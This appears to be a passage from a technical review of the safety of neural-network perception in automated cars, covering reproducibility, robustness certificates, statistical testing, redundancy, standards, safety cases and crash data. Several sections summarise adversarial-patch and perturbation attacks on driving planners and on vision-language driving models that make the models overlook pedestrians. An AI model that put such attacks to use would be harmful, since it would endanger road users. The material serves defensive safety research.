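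In some end-to-end systems, the planner uses the perception network's internal features. Retraining the perception network can change what those features mean, which can disrupt the planner even if every prediction improves. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2026) compares three remedies: retraining the planner from scratch, fine-tuning it, or leaving it unchanged and adding a small layer that converts the new features into the old form.

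### Justifying the choices

Abrecht and colleagues ask developers to explain why each decision in building a network was sensible or necessary, and to provide qualitative and quantitative evidence about its possible harmful effects. This covers the loss function, the architecture and the selection of training data, including synthetic images and extra copies of rare cases. It also covers the assumptions behind artificial changes to training images. For example, mirroring a street scene is harmless for most pedestrians in it, but turns a left-turn arrow into a right-turn arrow.

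Suitable evidence for a weight of 10 on pedestrians would include how many pedestrians the network misses with and without the weight, how many more false alarms it raises with it, and how the weight affects calibration and other classes. Abrecht and colleagues acknowledge that such analysis may not uncover every side effect.

Records of the data, code, settings and random seed let others check what the developers did, but may not let them recreate the network. Graphics processors can perform the same additions in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, and training can amplify these differences. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) reports 50 training runs of an image classifier with one seed and 50 with different seeds. The standard deviation of accuracy with one seed was 74 per cent of that with different seeds. Developers have to store the final weights to preserve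 the network.

Repeated runs can show whether an improvement was luck. In *EviScope*, Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026) added a small module to a camera-radar detector for trucks and trained the detector with and without it on seven seeds. They used the nuScenes detection score, which combines mAP with errors in position, size, direction and speed. The first two pairs of runs suggested a gain of about 1.5 points, but the average gain over all seven pairs was 0.31, with a standard error of 0.36. The seven runs without the module differed from each other by up to 1.51 points.

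After five pairs, the module also seemed to help with distant objects that returned few radar signals, raising the share found by an average of 1.68 percentage points. Lyu and colleagues wrote down in advance that the gain had to appear in both remaining pairs, but it appeared in neither. They estimate that they would need about 80 pairs, or 1,200 days of computing on one graphics processor, for an 80 per cent chance of confirming an overall effect as small as 0.31 points.

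A few runs are therefore weak evidence about small effects. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) notes that even if all four of its runs favoured one method, a simple test of the direction could not reach the usual 5 per cent significance level. If both methods were equally likely to come out ahead, all four runs would favour the same one by chance one time in eight. More runs on the same 31 test photographs would also not show how the detector would perform in new places or on different objects.

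Testing networks from repeated training runs evaluates the training procedure, but a carmaker installs one particular network, so developers also have to test the final, compressed version that will run in the car. If they train ten networks and release the one that does best in fog, its score will partly reflect luck, and they will need new images of fog to measure how well it performs there.

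## Verification, testing and the safety argument

Before releasing a network, a carmaker has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Its engineers can prove some properties of the network mathematically, measure how often it fails in tests, or add another detection channel to catch its misses. All three approaches depend on assumptions that are hard to defend for deep neural networks.

### What a robustness proof establishes

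A local robustness proof applies to one image $x$ and one limit ε on the size of a perturbation. If $z_y$ is the raw score of the correct class, the proof software, called a verifier, computes the smallest possible lead over every other class $j$:

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\big[z_y(x+\delta)-z_j(x+\delta)\big]$$

If this minimum is above zero for every other class, no perturbation within the limit can change the prediction. Unlike a failed PGD search, this result covers every attack within the limit, including those not yet invented.

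Exact proofs can take an impractical amount of time. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) analyses whether any input in a given region can produce an output in another given region. Every ReLU is either active and passes its input on, or inactive and outputs zero. Fixing the state of each ReLU turns the network into a weighted sum and the problem into a set of linear inequalities that a computer can solve quickly. A correct choice of states is therefore easy to check, which places the problem in the class NP. Finding that choice is hard, because 30 ReLUs have about a billion combinations of states and 300 have about 10⁹⁰. The problem is NP-complete, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in NP, and nobody knows such a method.

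Many verifiers therefore compute only a lower bound on the minimum, as *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes. A positive bound completes the proof, but a negative one is inconclusive. Suppose an input $x$ lies between −1 and 1, and a layer computes $a=x$ and $b=-x$. Their sum is always zero, but a verifier that tracks only the range of each value calculates a range of −2 to 2 for the sum. Such overestimates can build up over many layers until the bound is useless.

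Dense prediction multiplies the work of verification. A Cityscapes image has about 2.1 million pixels, each with 18 competing classes, so a full proof requires computing about 38 million minimums. A single ambiguous pixel at the edge of a car is enough to disprove the claim that the whole map is stable. Adding up separate results for each pixel also exaggerates the danger, because an attacker must use the same perturbation for all pixels.

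Verifiers still mostly handle small networks. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) note that the segmentation networks in verification competitions have had fewer than a million parameters. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) call neural network verification an open problem. Their competition ranked seven tools on 25 sets of problems, with at most six hours of computing per set. It awarded 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for a wrong one, because verifiers can contain errors themselves.

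### Certifying a segmentation map with random noise

Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the inside of the network. The software adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy and takes a vote at every pixel. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ, and a pixel would receive the class "road" in more than a share τ of all possible noisy copies, then "road" keeps its majority under any perturbation with an l-2 size of up to

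$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ at 0.25 and τ at 0.75, the certified radius $R$ is 0.17. The method works because a small perturbation shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap and the vote cannot change much.

Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, adapted randomized smoothing to segmentation with a method called SegCertify. The method uses only a sample of noisy copies of the image, so each pixel's result could be wrong by chance. If the chance of error were 0.001 per pixel, a Cityscapes image could contain about 2,100 false certificates. SegCertify uses stricter tests that keep the chance of any false certificate in the image below 0.001. It leaves a pixel unlabelled if the vote among the noisy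 copies is too close, which happens mostly where two classes meet.

The table shows results for HRNetV2, a large segmentation network, on 100 Cityscapes images. Shrinking the image before running the network removes some of the noise, which allows a larger radius.

| Version | Certified radius | Pixel accuracy (%) | mIoU (%) | Unlabelled pixels (%) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | None | 97 | 81 | 0 | 0.5 |
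| SegCertify, full width | 0.17 | 88 | 59 | 11 | 93 |
| SegCertify, half width | 0.34 | 86 | 54 | 10 | 76 |
| SegCertify, quarter width | 0.82 | 77 | 38 | 20 | 230 |

Most of the lost accuracy comes from training the network to tolerate noise. At full width, the noise-trained network had an mIoU of only 57 per cent even without certification. The guarantee also applies only to the vote, not to a single run of the network, so a car would need to compute the full vote for every frame.

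A later method, from *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024), leaves fewer pixels unlabelled by certifying a coarser class where the exact one is unstable. On PASCAL-Context, a set of everyday photographs, the share of unlabelled pixels fell from 20 to 16 per cent at a radius of 0.17. A certified label of "vehicle" would be more useful to a planner than no label.

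### Certificates in a tenth of a second

Massena and colleagues instead limited how much the network can amplify a change. They constrained each layer so that its output never changes by more than its input does, which gives the whole network a known Lipschitz limit $L$. If the leading class at a pixel is ahead by a margin $m$, an attacker needs a perturbation of at least

$$R_i=\frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

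to change the class there. The $\sqrt2$ arises because the cheapest attack lowers the leading score and raises its rival by $m/2$ each.

The Lipschitz limit also applies to all the pixels together, so an attacker has to divide the perturbation among them. A perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ can flip a group of pixels only if the sum of their $R_i^2$ is at most $\varepsilon^2$. For example, if every pixel has a radius of 0.01, a perturbation of size 0.1 can flip at most 100 of them.

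The researchers tested a constrained network similar to DeepLabV3, with four stages of 64 to 512 channels, on Cityscapes images of 1024 × 1024 pixels. At a radius of 0.1, they certified 81.8 per cent of pixels as correct in about 0.1 seconds per image. SegCertify reached 83.1 per cent on an unconstrained network but took 62 seconds. At a radius of 0.17, the constrained network reached 77.3 per cent and SegCertify 84.8 per cent. The constrained network is fast enough to consider for a car, and its certificates hold with certainty, whereas SegCertify's hold with a probability of 99.9 per cent.

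The method guarantees much less for pedestrians than these averages suggest. Massena and colleagues calculated the lowest IoU that an attacker might cause for the class "person". The IoU was 47.4 per cent without an attack, and the worst case was 31.8 per cent at a radius of 0.01, 11.4 per cent at 0.05 and 3.8 per cent at 0.1. A real attack would probably do less damage, because the calculation includes changes in the output that no image can produce. But a developer who reported only the 81.8 per cent would be hiding that the certificate protects almost none of the pixels that show people.

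The constraints also reduce accuracy. When the researchers trained for the highest accuracy, the constrained network had an mIoU of 51.8 per cent, compared with 64.6 per cent for the same design without constraints. Its predictions were still too fragile for useful certificates, so the researchers trained the certified version to favour stability over accuracy.

All of these radii are very small for a whole image. Changing every colour value of a 1024 × 1024 image by 1/255 produces a perturbation with an l-2 norm of 7.0, which is 41 times the radius of 0.17. Even barely visible sensor noise can therefore fall outside the certificate. The usual attack limit of 8/255 allows perturbations more than 300 times that radius.

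### Object detectors and the limits of certificates

Certifying a detector is harder because its output is a list of variable length. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) explain in *LipSSD* that a certificate has to cover the class, the box's position, the matching of boxes to objects and non-maximum suppression. They review three approaches. Cohen and colleagues bounded the worst-case IoU for single-object detectors. Nirala and Sarkar certified a modified YOLOv2 that finds runways in 128 × 128 pixel images. Chiang and colleagues extended randomized smoothing to boxes and classes, but used 2,000 runs of the network for one smoothed detection, which would take 20 seconds at 10 milliseconds per run.

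Lébé and colleagues constrained most layers of two detectors but not the final box calculation, so their method gives no certificate. It still made the detectors more robust in tests. On KITTI driving images, their version of the FCOS detector kept an mAP of 69.0 per cent under one attack, compared with 35.1 per cent for the standard version, but lost four points on clean images.

Larger certified radii would still leave most road hazards uncovered. A printed patch of 100 × 100 pixels that changes each colour value by half its range has an l-2 norm of about 87. Fog and rain change far more of the image than the certificates allow. None of these studies certified an optical-flow network.

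More fundamentally, the proof covers only small changes to a particular image. If the detector misses a pedestrian in that image, the proof can only show that it will keep missing the pedestrian after those changes. Engineers would prefer to prove that the detector finds every pedestrian, but nobody can write a formula for the set of all images that contain one. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) concludes that networks' correctness cannot be guaranteed globally because they are black boxes. Developers therefore have to estimate performance on new images from tests.

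### How much a test without failures can show

If a detector misses each pedestrian with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that it misses none in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest miss rate that remains plausible after a perfect test:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a detector finds all of the 30,000 pedestrians in a test, its developers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that its miss rate is below 1 in 10,000. If it misses one, the upper limit on the miss rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of pedestrians in the test, and the developers need about 47,000 pedestrians to support the same claim.

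Testing against a target rate of fatal accidents requires an enormous number of labelled frames. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) start from German traffic in 2019, which had about one death per 250 million kilometres. In their most favourable case, one frame for every 10 metres is enough, which gives 25 billion frames. The factor of 3 raises this to 75 billion. They also require the automated car to be ten times as safe as a human driver and allot half of the acceptable risk to perception errors, which brings the total to 1.5 trillion frames. Labelling them would cost about €1.2 trillion, a third of Germany's annual economic output at the time.

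The researchers acknowledge that several of these factors are rough assumptions. Their least favourable case needs about 15,000 times as many frames as the favourable one, but even a hundredfold reduction in the favourable case would leave 15 billion frames to label. The calculation rules out a direct statistical proof of safety, though the car may still be safe.

Correlated frames make a test look larger than it is. Suppose a test set has 10,000 frames that show 200 pedestrians for 50 frames each. If the detector finds each person either in all 50 frames or in none, the test contains only 200 independent trials. The upper limit on the miss rate after a perfect result is then 1.5 per cent, not 0.03 per cent. Real correlations are usually weaker, but developers have to measure them before they can state a limit. Counting each approach to a pedestrian as one trial is safer, though approaches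 on the same street on the same evening may still share a cause of failure.

The limit also applies only to the exact network tested. After retraining or compression, developers can run the stored images through the new version, but any images they used to guide the changes are no longer a fair test of it. They cannot replay a test drive in the same way, because the new network might have made the car brake earlier, and the camera would then have recorded different images.

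### When two channels miss the same pedestrian

Redundancy seems to offer a way around these numbers. If two detection channels each miss one pedestrian in 10,000 and their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian only once in 100 million. More generally, if ρ is the correlation between their misses, the joint miss rate is

$$P(\text{both miss})=p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

With a correlation of only 0.1, the joint rate is about 1 in 100,000. This is a thousand times worse than with independent channels.

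If developers could assume independence, they would also need only about 37,000 trials for each channel, whereas testing the joint rate directly takes about 300 million trials without a joint miss. But Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving a sufficiently low correlation takes roughly as much data as testing the complete system directly, so redundancy can make the car safer without making its safety much easier to prove.

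Networks trained for the same task tend to make the same mistakes. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small image classifiers on handwritten letters and on CIFAR-10. The correlation between their errors was 0.71 to 0.74 when both learned from the same images and 0.57 to 0.66 when they learned from separate halves of the data. Using different architectures or starting weights made almost no difference. At a correlation of 0.57 and a low error rate, a second network would catch only about 43 per cent of the first one's errors.

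Training with an extra loss could remove the correlation between the networks' errors, but it made the individual networks worse. Giving the networks different views of a three-dimensional digit worked better but did not make their errors independent. These classifiers were wrong on about 9 to 34 per cent of images, far more often than a detector in a car should be, so the exact correlations may not apply to driving. The results still show that developers cannot assume two networks make independent errors just because they were trained separately.

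Different types of sensor should share fewer weaknesses. For example, low sun can blind a camera while radar still measures distance. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that faults outside the individual sensor can remove this advantage. If the stored position of a sensor is wrong, its measurements no longer line up with the others, although every sensor appears to be working normally. Software can also freeze or delay the data before the car combines them. The study classifies such faults but does not measure how often they make several sensors fail together.

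Redundancy also increases false alarms if the car brakes whenever either channel reports a pedestrian. Two channels that each raise one false alarm an hour would together raise up to two an hour. Requiring both to agree would remove most of these alarms, but the car would then miss every pedestrian that either channel misses.

### Standards written for faults and code

Four documents shape most safety arguments for automated cars.

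| Document | What developers have to do | Where neural networks fit badly |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Rate each hazard, then design and test the system to match the rating | Code inspection and coverage reveal little about learned weights |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Find triggering conditions, show that the risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and monitor cars in use | A trigger may be a pattern of pixels that people cannot describe |
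| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Follow a safety process for AI components, with more attention to data and tools | Developers need error-rate targets that may not exist |
| UL 4600 (2022 edition) | Justify safety claims rigorously, including those about adversarial weaknesses and non-determinism | Nobody can fully explain the computation behind the claims |

ISO 26262 deals with hazards caused by faults in electrical and electronic systems. Developers rate how severe the harm could be, how often the situation occurs and how well a driver could control it. These ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which ranges from A to D, with D the strictest.

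For software, the standard calls for inspections and measures of structural coverage, such as the share of program statements that the tests have executed. In ordinary software, low coverage shows that some branches are untested. A neural network usually performs the same arithmetic operations on every image, so a single photograph can execute all of its code while providing almost no evidence about how the network handles other photographs. Borg, Englund and colleagues (2019), in *Safely Entering the Deep*, held workshops with Swedish automotive experts and concluded that ISO 26262 "largely contravenes the nature of DNNs". They were writing about the first edition, but the 2018 edition still does not mention deep neural networks, according to Pavlitska and colleagues.

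ISO 21448 fits better because it does not depend on faults, although it does not mention deep neural networks either. Its method works well if engineers can name the triggering conditions, such as low sun or a snow-covered sign. The method is harder to apply to a brittle network, whose failures may have no trigger that a person would notice.

ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles, extends the V-model of ISO 26262, in which every design stage has a matching test stage (*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, 2025). *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes developers have already converted the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The paper says they have not done this for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves in some conditions but can ask the driver to take over. Without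 a target error rate, a carmaker cannot tell whether a detector's miss rate is low enough, even after measuring it precisely.

### Rating safety and security together

Hazard analysis under ISO 26262 includes how often a dangerous situation occurs. That frequency is not very meaningful for an attack, because the attacker chooses the time and place. Under the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434, analysts instead assess how feasible the attack is and how much damage it could do. The table gives one threat for each of the five limitations that Pavlitska and colleagues analyzed under both standards.

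| Limitation | Example of a threat | Feasibility | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of generalization | An unfamiliar object makes the network fail | Medium | High |
| Lack of robustness | A sticker on a vehicle makes the network see an empty road | Medium | High |
| Lack of explainability | An attacker causes errors that nobody can trace | Medium | Medium |
| Lack of plausibility | An object that makes no physical sense causes wrong control decisions | Low | Medium |
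| Lack of efficiency | Rapid changes in the scene slow the network down | Medium | Medium |

The two analyses sometimes led to different priorities. The researchers rated implausible outputs as a fairly low safety risk, partly because a driver may be able to regain control, but as a higher security risk because an attacker could cause them deliberately. For attacks on robustness, they noted that a Level 4 car has no driver to fall back on.

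The researchers based the ratings on their own judgement, without using incident data or asking a wider group of experts, and they describe this subjectivity as the main limitation. The table is therefore useful for deciding what to investigate, but it is not evidence of how often the problems occur. Experiments could improve some of the ratings. For example, the mostly unsuccessful sign attacks on production cars suggest that the feasibility of a physical attack depends heavily on the car.

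### A safety argument for one pedestrian detector

A safety case combines such evidence into a chain of claims that an outside assessor can check. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) lists earlier examples, including one for pedestrian detection at crossings and one for SMIRK, a system that brakes automatically for pedestrians. In *Deep Neural Networks and Data for Automated Driving* (Fingscheidt, Gottschalk and Houben, 2022), Burton and colleagues build an assurance case for perception functions and propose acceptance criteria. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* reports that AMLAS, a published method for building these arguments, concentrates on development. A carmaker therefore also has to add claims about the period when the car is in use.

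Suppose a carmaker wants to approve a camera-based detector for automatic braking in towns, at up to 50 km/h. An encounter is one approach to one pedestrian, and a miss is an encounter in which the detector fails to report the pedestrian in time for the car to stop. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

| Claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The car stops if the detector reports the pedestrian in time | Braking tests on wet and dry roads | Worn tyres or ice |
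| One miss in 10,000 encounters is acceptable, given the other safeguards | Hazard analysis and simulated driving | The target depends on assumptions about the tracker and planner |
| The detector meets this target on the test data | 30,000 independent encounters without a miss | Related encounters, or a change to the network after the test |
| The test encounters represent those the car will meet | A sampling plan and records from cars on the road | Unknown conditions that make the detector fail |
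| Radar catches most of the remaining misses | Both channels tested on the same encounters | Causes that affect both channels |
| The carmaker will notice if performance gets worse | Monitoring of cars in use | A missed pedestrian may leave no record |

A robustness certificate could support the claim about the test data by showing that tiny changes to those images would not have altered the result, but it would not support the claim that the images are representative of what the system will encounter on the road.

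The claim that the test data are representative is the weakest step in the argument. If 1 per cent of encounters on the road are of a kind absent from the test set, and the detector misses half of them, its real miss rate is at least 1 in 200, fifty times the target, even though it missed nothing in the test. If that kind made up only 1 in 5,000 encounters, missing half of them would still be enough to bring the miss rate up to the target.

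Every automated system has this problem to some extent, but it is worse for a neural network because engineers who do not know which features the network relies on cannot make sure that the test data vary those features. Abrecht and colleagues warn that, for such complex data, it is very difficult to draw independent samples that match the real distribution, especially for rare events.

The carmaker could reduce the gap by running the detector in ordinary cars before letting it control the brakes. Whenever radar tracked a person-sized object that the camera network had not reported, the car would save the images for people to check. This would reveal kinds of encounter that nobody had thought to include in the test, but not pedestrians whom both sensors had missed.

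## How perception errors carry through to driving

Whether missing a pedestrian causes harm depends on when the miss happens, how long it lasts and whether another part of the system makes up for it. A detector can miss a pedestrian in twenty video frames without harm, but detecting one half a second too late can cause a collision.

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a pedestrian standing in the road 60 metres ahead. If it takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 21 metres to stop. The detector therefore has about 2.8 seconds to find the pedestrian in time to stop. A miss that lasts two seconds delays the braking but harms nobody. If the detector doesn't find the pedestrian until they are 15 metres away, the car is still travelling at about 32 km/h when it hits them.

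A stored map and the planner, like the tracker and other sensors, can keep a perception error from affecting the driving. The map can supply a stop sign that the camera cannot read, and the planner can slow down beside parked cars whether or not the detector has found anyone there. Later software can also make an error worse, as it did in the Tempe crash when the classifications kept changing.

### Worse tracking, almost the same planned path

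UniAD is an end-to-end driving network, trained as a whole to turn camera images into a planned path. It also outputs detections, tracks, a lane map and forecasts of other road users' movements, so researchers can measure perception and planning in the same system. *FlowAD* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared UniAD with and without its use of earlier frames on nuScenes, a dataset of recorded drives.

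| Output | Measure | With earlier frames | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | mAP (higher is better) | 0.380 | 0.356 |
| Tracking | Average accuracy (higher is better) | 0.359 | 0.303 |
| Forecasts | Average error in metres | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Planned path | Distance from the recorded path in metres | 1.03 | 1.08 |
| Planned path | Collision rate (%) | 0.31 | 0.33 |

Tracking accuracy fell by 16 per cent and the forecast error rose by 21 per cent, but the collision rate hardly changed. The nuScenes validation set has about 6,000 labelled frames, so a difference of 0.02 percentage points in the collision rate is roughly one frame.

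This could mean that the planner compensates for tracking errors, but the test is poorly suited to revealing cases where it does not. The network planned a path for each recorded frame, but its plans did not affect the frames that followed. A car that brakes late should be closer to the pedestrian in the next frame, but the recording could not reflect this, so errors could not build up.

Guo and colleagues conclude instead that current planners make too little use of how the car's own movement changes what it sees. They propose counting the frames that pass before a planner responds correctly, which would reveal delays that an average collision rate can hide.

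### Driving without a list of objects

In the modular design, separate components detect objects, predict their movement and plan a path. Many newer systems first combine the features from all cameras into one bird's-eye-view map, a grid of the surroundings seen from above. An occupancy network also estimates whether each cell is occupied, even if the object belongs to no known class. This is still dense prediction, with 40,000 outputs for a grid that covers 100 × 100 metres in half-metre cells.

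End-to-end planners can use the bird's-eye-view features without an explicit list of objects. Guo and colleagues describe a more recent move towards vision-language models, which combine an image network with a language model and can describe a scene in words before recommending an action.

We cannot tell from research models which of these outputs a production car computes. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities, and its safety page reports their mileage and crashes but not what their networks output. This crash record is therefore evidence about the complete system and cannot show whether one network design is safer than another.

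### Perturbations that change the planned path

Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026), in *Off the Rails*, tested three versions of GTRS, the path-scoring planner that Motzkus and Bernhard analysed, along with a similar planner, DiffusionDrive. They changed only the front camera image, by at most 8/255 per colour value. One perturbation disturbed the image features as much as possible without regard to the driving, and another aimed directly at producing unsafe paths. All figures are percentages of scenarios.

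| Planner | Collisions, clean | Collisions, features disturbed | Collisions, unsafe path targeted | Off road, clean | Off road, features disturbed | Off road, unsafe path targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0 | 1.0 | 38.4 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 32.0 |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3 | 16.0 | 50.7 | 3.5 | 15.9 | 60.4 |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5 | 11.2 | 45.0 | 0.4 | 17.0 | 47.9 |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9 | 5.7 | 25.8 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 10.5 |

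Measuring only how much a perturbation disturbs a planner's features is a poor way to predict the danger. DiffusionDrive drove almost normally with disturbed features, but a perturbation within the same limit that targeted the path raised its collision rate to 38.4 per cent. With disturbed features, the GTRS planners left the road much more often, although GTRS-Dense had slightly fewer collisions.

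Another experiment simulated a patch on a nearby vehicle, with the same pattern in every scene. The patch raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 1.3 to 13.6 per cent, while a random pattern raised it to only 2.2 per cent. GTRS-DP's rate rose only from 9.3 to 10.7 per cent. Without any perturbation, GTRS-Aug collided in 9.5 per cent of scenarios in the first experiment and 2.6 per cent in the patch experiment, so the rates depend heavily on the choice of scenes.

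These are collisions between planned paths and road users in NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives in which other road users do not react to the car. The planners also had no separate check that could reject an unsafe path. Bouzidi and colleagues recommend adding one, and a production car may already have one. But the check needs the obstacles' positions, so a designer who removes the object list or occupancy map from the planner may still need to keep one of them for the check.

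### Vision-language models that overlook a pedestrian

A vision-language model can describe a scene fluently and still leave out the person in front of the car. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) tested three such models in the CARLA simulator, with a patch on a bus shelter near a pedestrian crossing. The table gives percentages of video frames.

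| Model | Pedestrian mentioned, no patch | Pedestrian mentioned, with patch | Unsafe recommendation, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 92.3 | 21.2 | 73.1 |
| OmniDrive | 89.7 | 34.8 | 71.8 |
| LeapVAD | 94.6 | 48.2 | 68.4 |

In a second scenario, a patch on a motorway billboard led the models to recommend turning towards a concrete barrier in 76 to 82 per cent of frames. Without an attack, the models recommended the unsafe action in 3.8 to 6.3 per cent of frames across both scenarios.

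The failures lasted 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive frames on average. The frames were half a second apart, so a car at 30 km/h would cover about 25 metres during such a failure. Software that waits for three to five frames to agree would not have filtered the failure out.

The study measured recommendations rather than collisions, so it does not show how often a complete car would have hit the pedestrian. Its detection measure is also rough. It searches the model's description for words such as "pedestrian" or "crossing", so a sentence saying that no pedestrian is present could count as a detection.

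Planners that don't use an object list still share several properties with perception networks. Both studies show that they are brittle. A small shift in the scores can replace one planned path with another, just as it can change which box non-maximum suppression keeps. The planner's score for a path can also be overconfident, and it depends on features that nobody specified.

The internal computation becomes harder to check because engineers no longer have a list of detected pedestrians to compare with labelled images. A written description is not a reliable substitute. The LeapVAD figures imply that in at least one frame in six, the model used a word for a pedestrian or crossing and still recommended accelerating.

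### Investigations into cameras and traffic violations

Crash reports often describe what a car did without establishing which component failed. 新浪网's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026) reports that in October 2025 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating about 2.88 million Teslas with the Full Self-Driving system. Cars using the system had run red lights and entered oncoming lanes. A car could run a red light because a network misread the light or because a planner mishandled a correct reading.

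Another NHTSA investigation of the same system directly concerns perception. According to *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 快科技 that cites the news site Electrek, it covers about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which sun glare, fog or airborne dust had degraded the cameras. By July 2026, the investigation had reached engineering analysis, the last stage before NHTSA closes a case or pursues a recall.

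Tesla announced in 2021 that it was removing the forward radar from two of its models. NHTSA has demanded records related to an internal Tesla document about radar, which it believes may show that the company knew of weaknesses in relying on cameras alone, but the investigation had not established this when the report appeared.

Nine crashes do not give a failure rate, because the number of miles driven in glare, fog or dust is missing. Crash counts also exclude every case in which the driver noticed the problem and took over. But the crash conditions are consistent with laboratory evidence that degraded images make detectors miss objects, and a car that relies on cameras alone has no radar or lidar to detect what the cameras miss.

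### Driverless cars compared with human drivers

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, has published an independent analysis of Waymo's crashes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same areas. Companies had to report even trivial contacts, so the researchers read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They counted 64 Waymo crashes that met this standard, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

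Waymo's own analysis compares its crash rates over 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with human crash rates in the same cities. It adjusts the human rates for where Waymo's cars drive and adds an estimate of unreported injury crashes. An earlier company study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, covers 56.7 million miles.

| Analysis | Driverless miles (million) | Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers (%) | 95% interval (%) |
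|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS | 50 | Police-reportable | 68 | 60 to 75 |
| IIHS | 50 | With injury | 81 | 68 to 89 |
| Waymo | 56.7 | With injury, between vehicles at intersections | 96 | 87 to 99 |
| Waymo | 271.3 | With injury | 82 | About 79 to 85 |
| Waymo | 271.3 | With serious injury or death | 95 | About 85 to 99 |

The last two intervals are calculated from Waymo's published rates, treating the human benchmark as exact. The two analyses use different methods, so their agreement on injury crashes is reassuring, although both rely on Waymo's mileage and crash reports.

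*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than the overall driving population and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent car models.

Crashes involving driverless cars injure people less often than those involving human drivers, partly because driverless cars often travel empty. In the IIHS data, 31 of the 64 cars had nobody inside. Among crashes severe enough for a fair comparison, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found an injury in 28 per cent of those involving driverless cars, compared with 66 per cent for human drivers. The share was 44 per cent when the driverless car was occupied, so empty cars explained about 42 per cent of the gap.

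But they cannot explain the whole reduction in crashes. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in its car, and crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle were also 82 per cent less frequent.

Some types of crash are better evidence about perception than the total. If the cars often failed to detect people or fixed objects, they should hit them more often. Waymo reports 7 pedestrian crashes with injuries where the benchmark predicts 93, and 2 single-vehicle crashes with injuries where it predicts 72. The IIHS data can't confirm the pedestrian result because they include only one pedestrian crash, and the 95 per cent interval runs from 3 to 169 per cent of the human rate.

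False detections should cause cars to brake unnecessarily and be hit from behind more often. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were rear-ended 40 per cent less often than human-driven cars. The confidence interval just includes no difference, so the reduction could be chance, but a large increase is unlikely.

### How far the crash rates apply

On a favourable reading, a complete driving system can limit the harm from its networks' errors. Laboratory attacks can reduce a segmentation network's accuracy to zero, yet driverless taxis injure far fewer people than human drivers over the same distance. Waymo's cars have lidar and radar as well as cameras, and they can ask remote staff for help in unusual situations. They also drive on roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The crash rates reflect the combined effect of the networks and these safeguards, so they do not show that the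 networks themselves are robust.

They also do not show how safe the cars are in rare events. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles. At that rate, there would be about six over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. A fleet with half the human rate would average three over that distance, and would have only about a one-in-five chance of showing a statistically clear difference. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to assess fatal crashes separately.

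An operator may suspend service in some rare conditions before they cause a crash. Waymo suspended service in Atlanta when its cars could not handle floods, according to a headline in Claims Journal (2026). Stopping is a reasonable response, but the miles driven on other days provide little evidence about how the cars handle floods.

Even a billion miles of ordinary driving without a crash may reveal little about how a car responds to a deliberate attack, because ordinary traffic may contain no attacks. Tests of sign attacks on production cars are more relevant. Most of these attacks failed, but the tests covered only a few car models and types of attack.

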